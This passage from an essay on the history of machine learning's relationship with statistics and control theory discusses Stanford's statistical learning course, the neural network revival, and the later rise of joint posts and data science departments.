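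In this case the noise model is necessary, so control theorists were right to keep it. But keeping it meant that system identification concentrated for a long time on linear equations with a few coefficients, for which correcting for noise is manageable.

Statistics partly absorbed machine learning at Stanford. According to *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!*, by 2008 the statistics department taught a course on "statistical learning" whose content was extremely similar to that of the computer science department's machine learning course. The computer science course had a large open-ended project, while the statistics course had traditional problems and tests. In *A Brief History of Statistical Learning*, James (2013) describes statistical learning as a new subfield of statistics "inspired by the advent of machine learning and other disciplines".

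Friedman also won awards, which were another of his tests. According to the list of honours in Fisher's interview, he won the prize for paper of the year in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* for 1980 and 1985, and gave the Wald Lectures, one of the highest honours in mathematical statistics, in 2009. At least one leading department could take in a good part of machine learning, and the wider profession rewarded Friedman for his work.

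The Stanford statisticians mainly adopted methods they could rewrite as regressions, such as trees and boosting. The revival of deep networks happened elsewhere. Researchers in system identification were similarly selective. I suspect that if either discipline had absorbed machine learning in the 1970s, it would have kept the parts closest to its existing tools, and work on deep networks would have had to continue elsewhere.

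Machine learning can also change the institutions that absorb it. MIT's control laboratory worked on neuro-dynamic programming in the 1990s and hired machine learning researchers after 2000. It became part of a new institute for data, systems and society in 2015 and joined MIT's college of computing in 2020. Computer science changed even more. By the 2010s the NIPS conference, which had begun outside mainstream AI, was much larger than the main American AI conference. When Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the leading European AI conference in 2011, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, few were interested. Machine learning researchers worked in computer science departments but largely kept their own conferences and standards.

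### The case for staying apart

This suggests that the separation may have been useful. When several communities judge ideas by different standards, an idea needs the support of only one to survive. Kass, who is not hostile to traditional statistics, writes that computer scientists largely ignored it and "plunged ahead with inventive methods, often succeeding".

Neural networks are the obvious example. In 2008 Brendan O'Connor, the blogger who compared the Stanford courses, wrote that there was a good case that much of the research on them had been "much ado about nothing", and that they had fallen from favour in mainstream machine learning. O'Connor was well informed, and many experts would have agreed with him. A unified discipline with one set of referees might have acted on that view. Instead, small groups in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano kept working on neural networks, and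 the Toronto group won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

One weakness of the argument is that we remember the ideas that succeeded. Nobody has counted the bad ideas that separate standards also kept alive, or the years people spent rediscovering known results such as backpropagation, which had several inventors. Researchers could also have kept different standards while reading each other's journals, which would have avoided much of the waste that Matloff complains about.

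### Joint posts and new names

Statisticians had been calling for reform since the late 1970s. After a 2002 workshop on the future of statistics, funded by the US National Science Foundation, David Madigan and Werner Stuetzle wrote that statistics "is an engineering discipline" and that its courses still taught people to extract as much as possible from limited data. Breiman called the workshop's report "a step into the past". Matloff later asked for more joint appointments with computer science, less emphasis on significance tests, and computing even in mathematical courses.

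Universities have since brought statistics and computing closer together. Carnegie Mellon opened a machine learning department in its school of computer science in 2006, and Wasserman, a statistician, taught and supervised students there. In 2015 the University of Michigan announced a $100 million data science programme and planned to hire 35 faculty. Yale and Carnegie Mellon renamed their statistics departments "Statistics and Data Science" in 2017. In 2023 Berkeley placed statistics and computing together in a new college.

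The new data science programmes taught much that statistics departments already taught, and many statisticians felt that others were appropriating their subject. The American Statistical Association responded by claiming a place in data science. Its 2015 statement named statistics and machine learning together as one of the field's three foundations, alongside databases and distributed computing. A 2023 history of AI in its magazine, Amstat News, went further and called regression methods "the backbone of machine learning and AI algorithms". Britain's Royal Statistical Society started a journal for data science and AI in 2024.

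New names and budgets are weak evidence of absorption, since a department can change its name without changing its courses. Friedman's tests are stricter, requiring above all that a department teach the practice to undergraduates and give tenure to people who are good at it. Joint posts like Wasserman's come closer to meeting them, because the same person has to satisfy both colleagues who want a theorem and colleagues who want a result by the next deadline.
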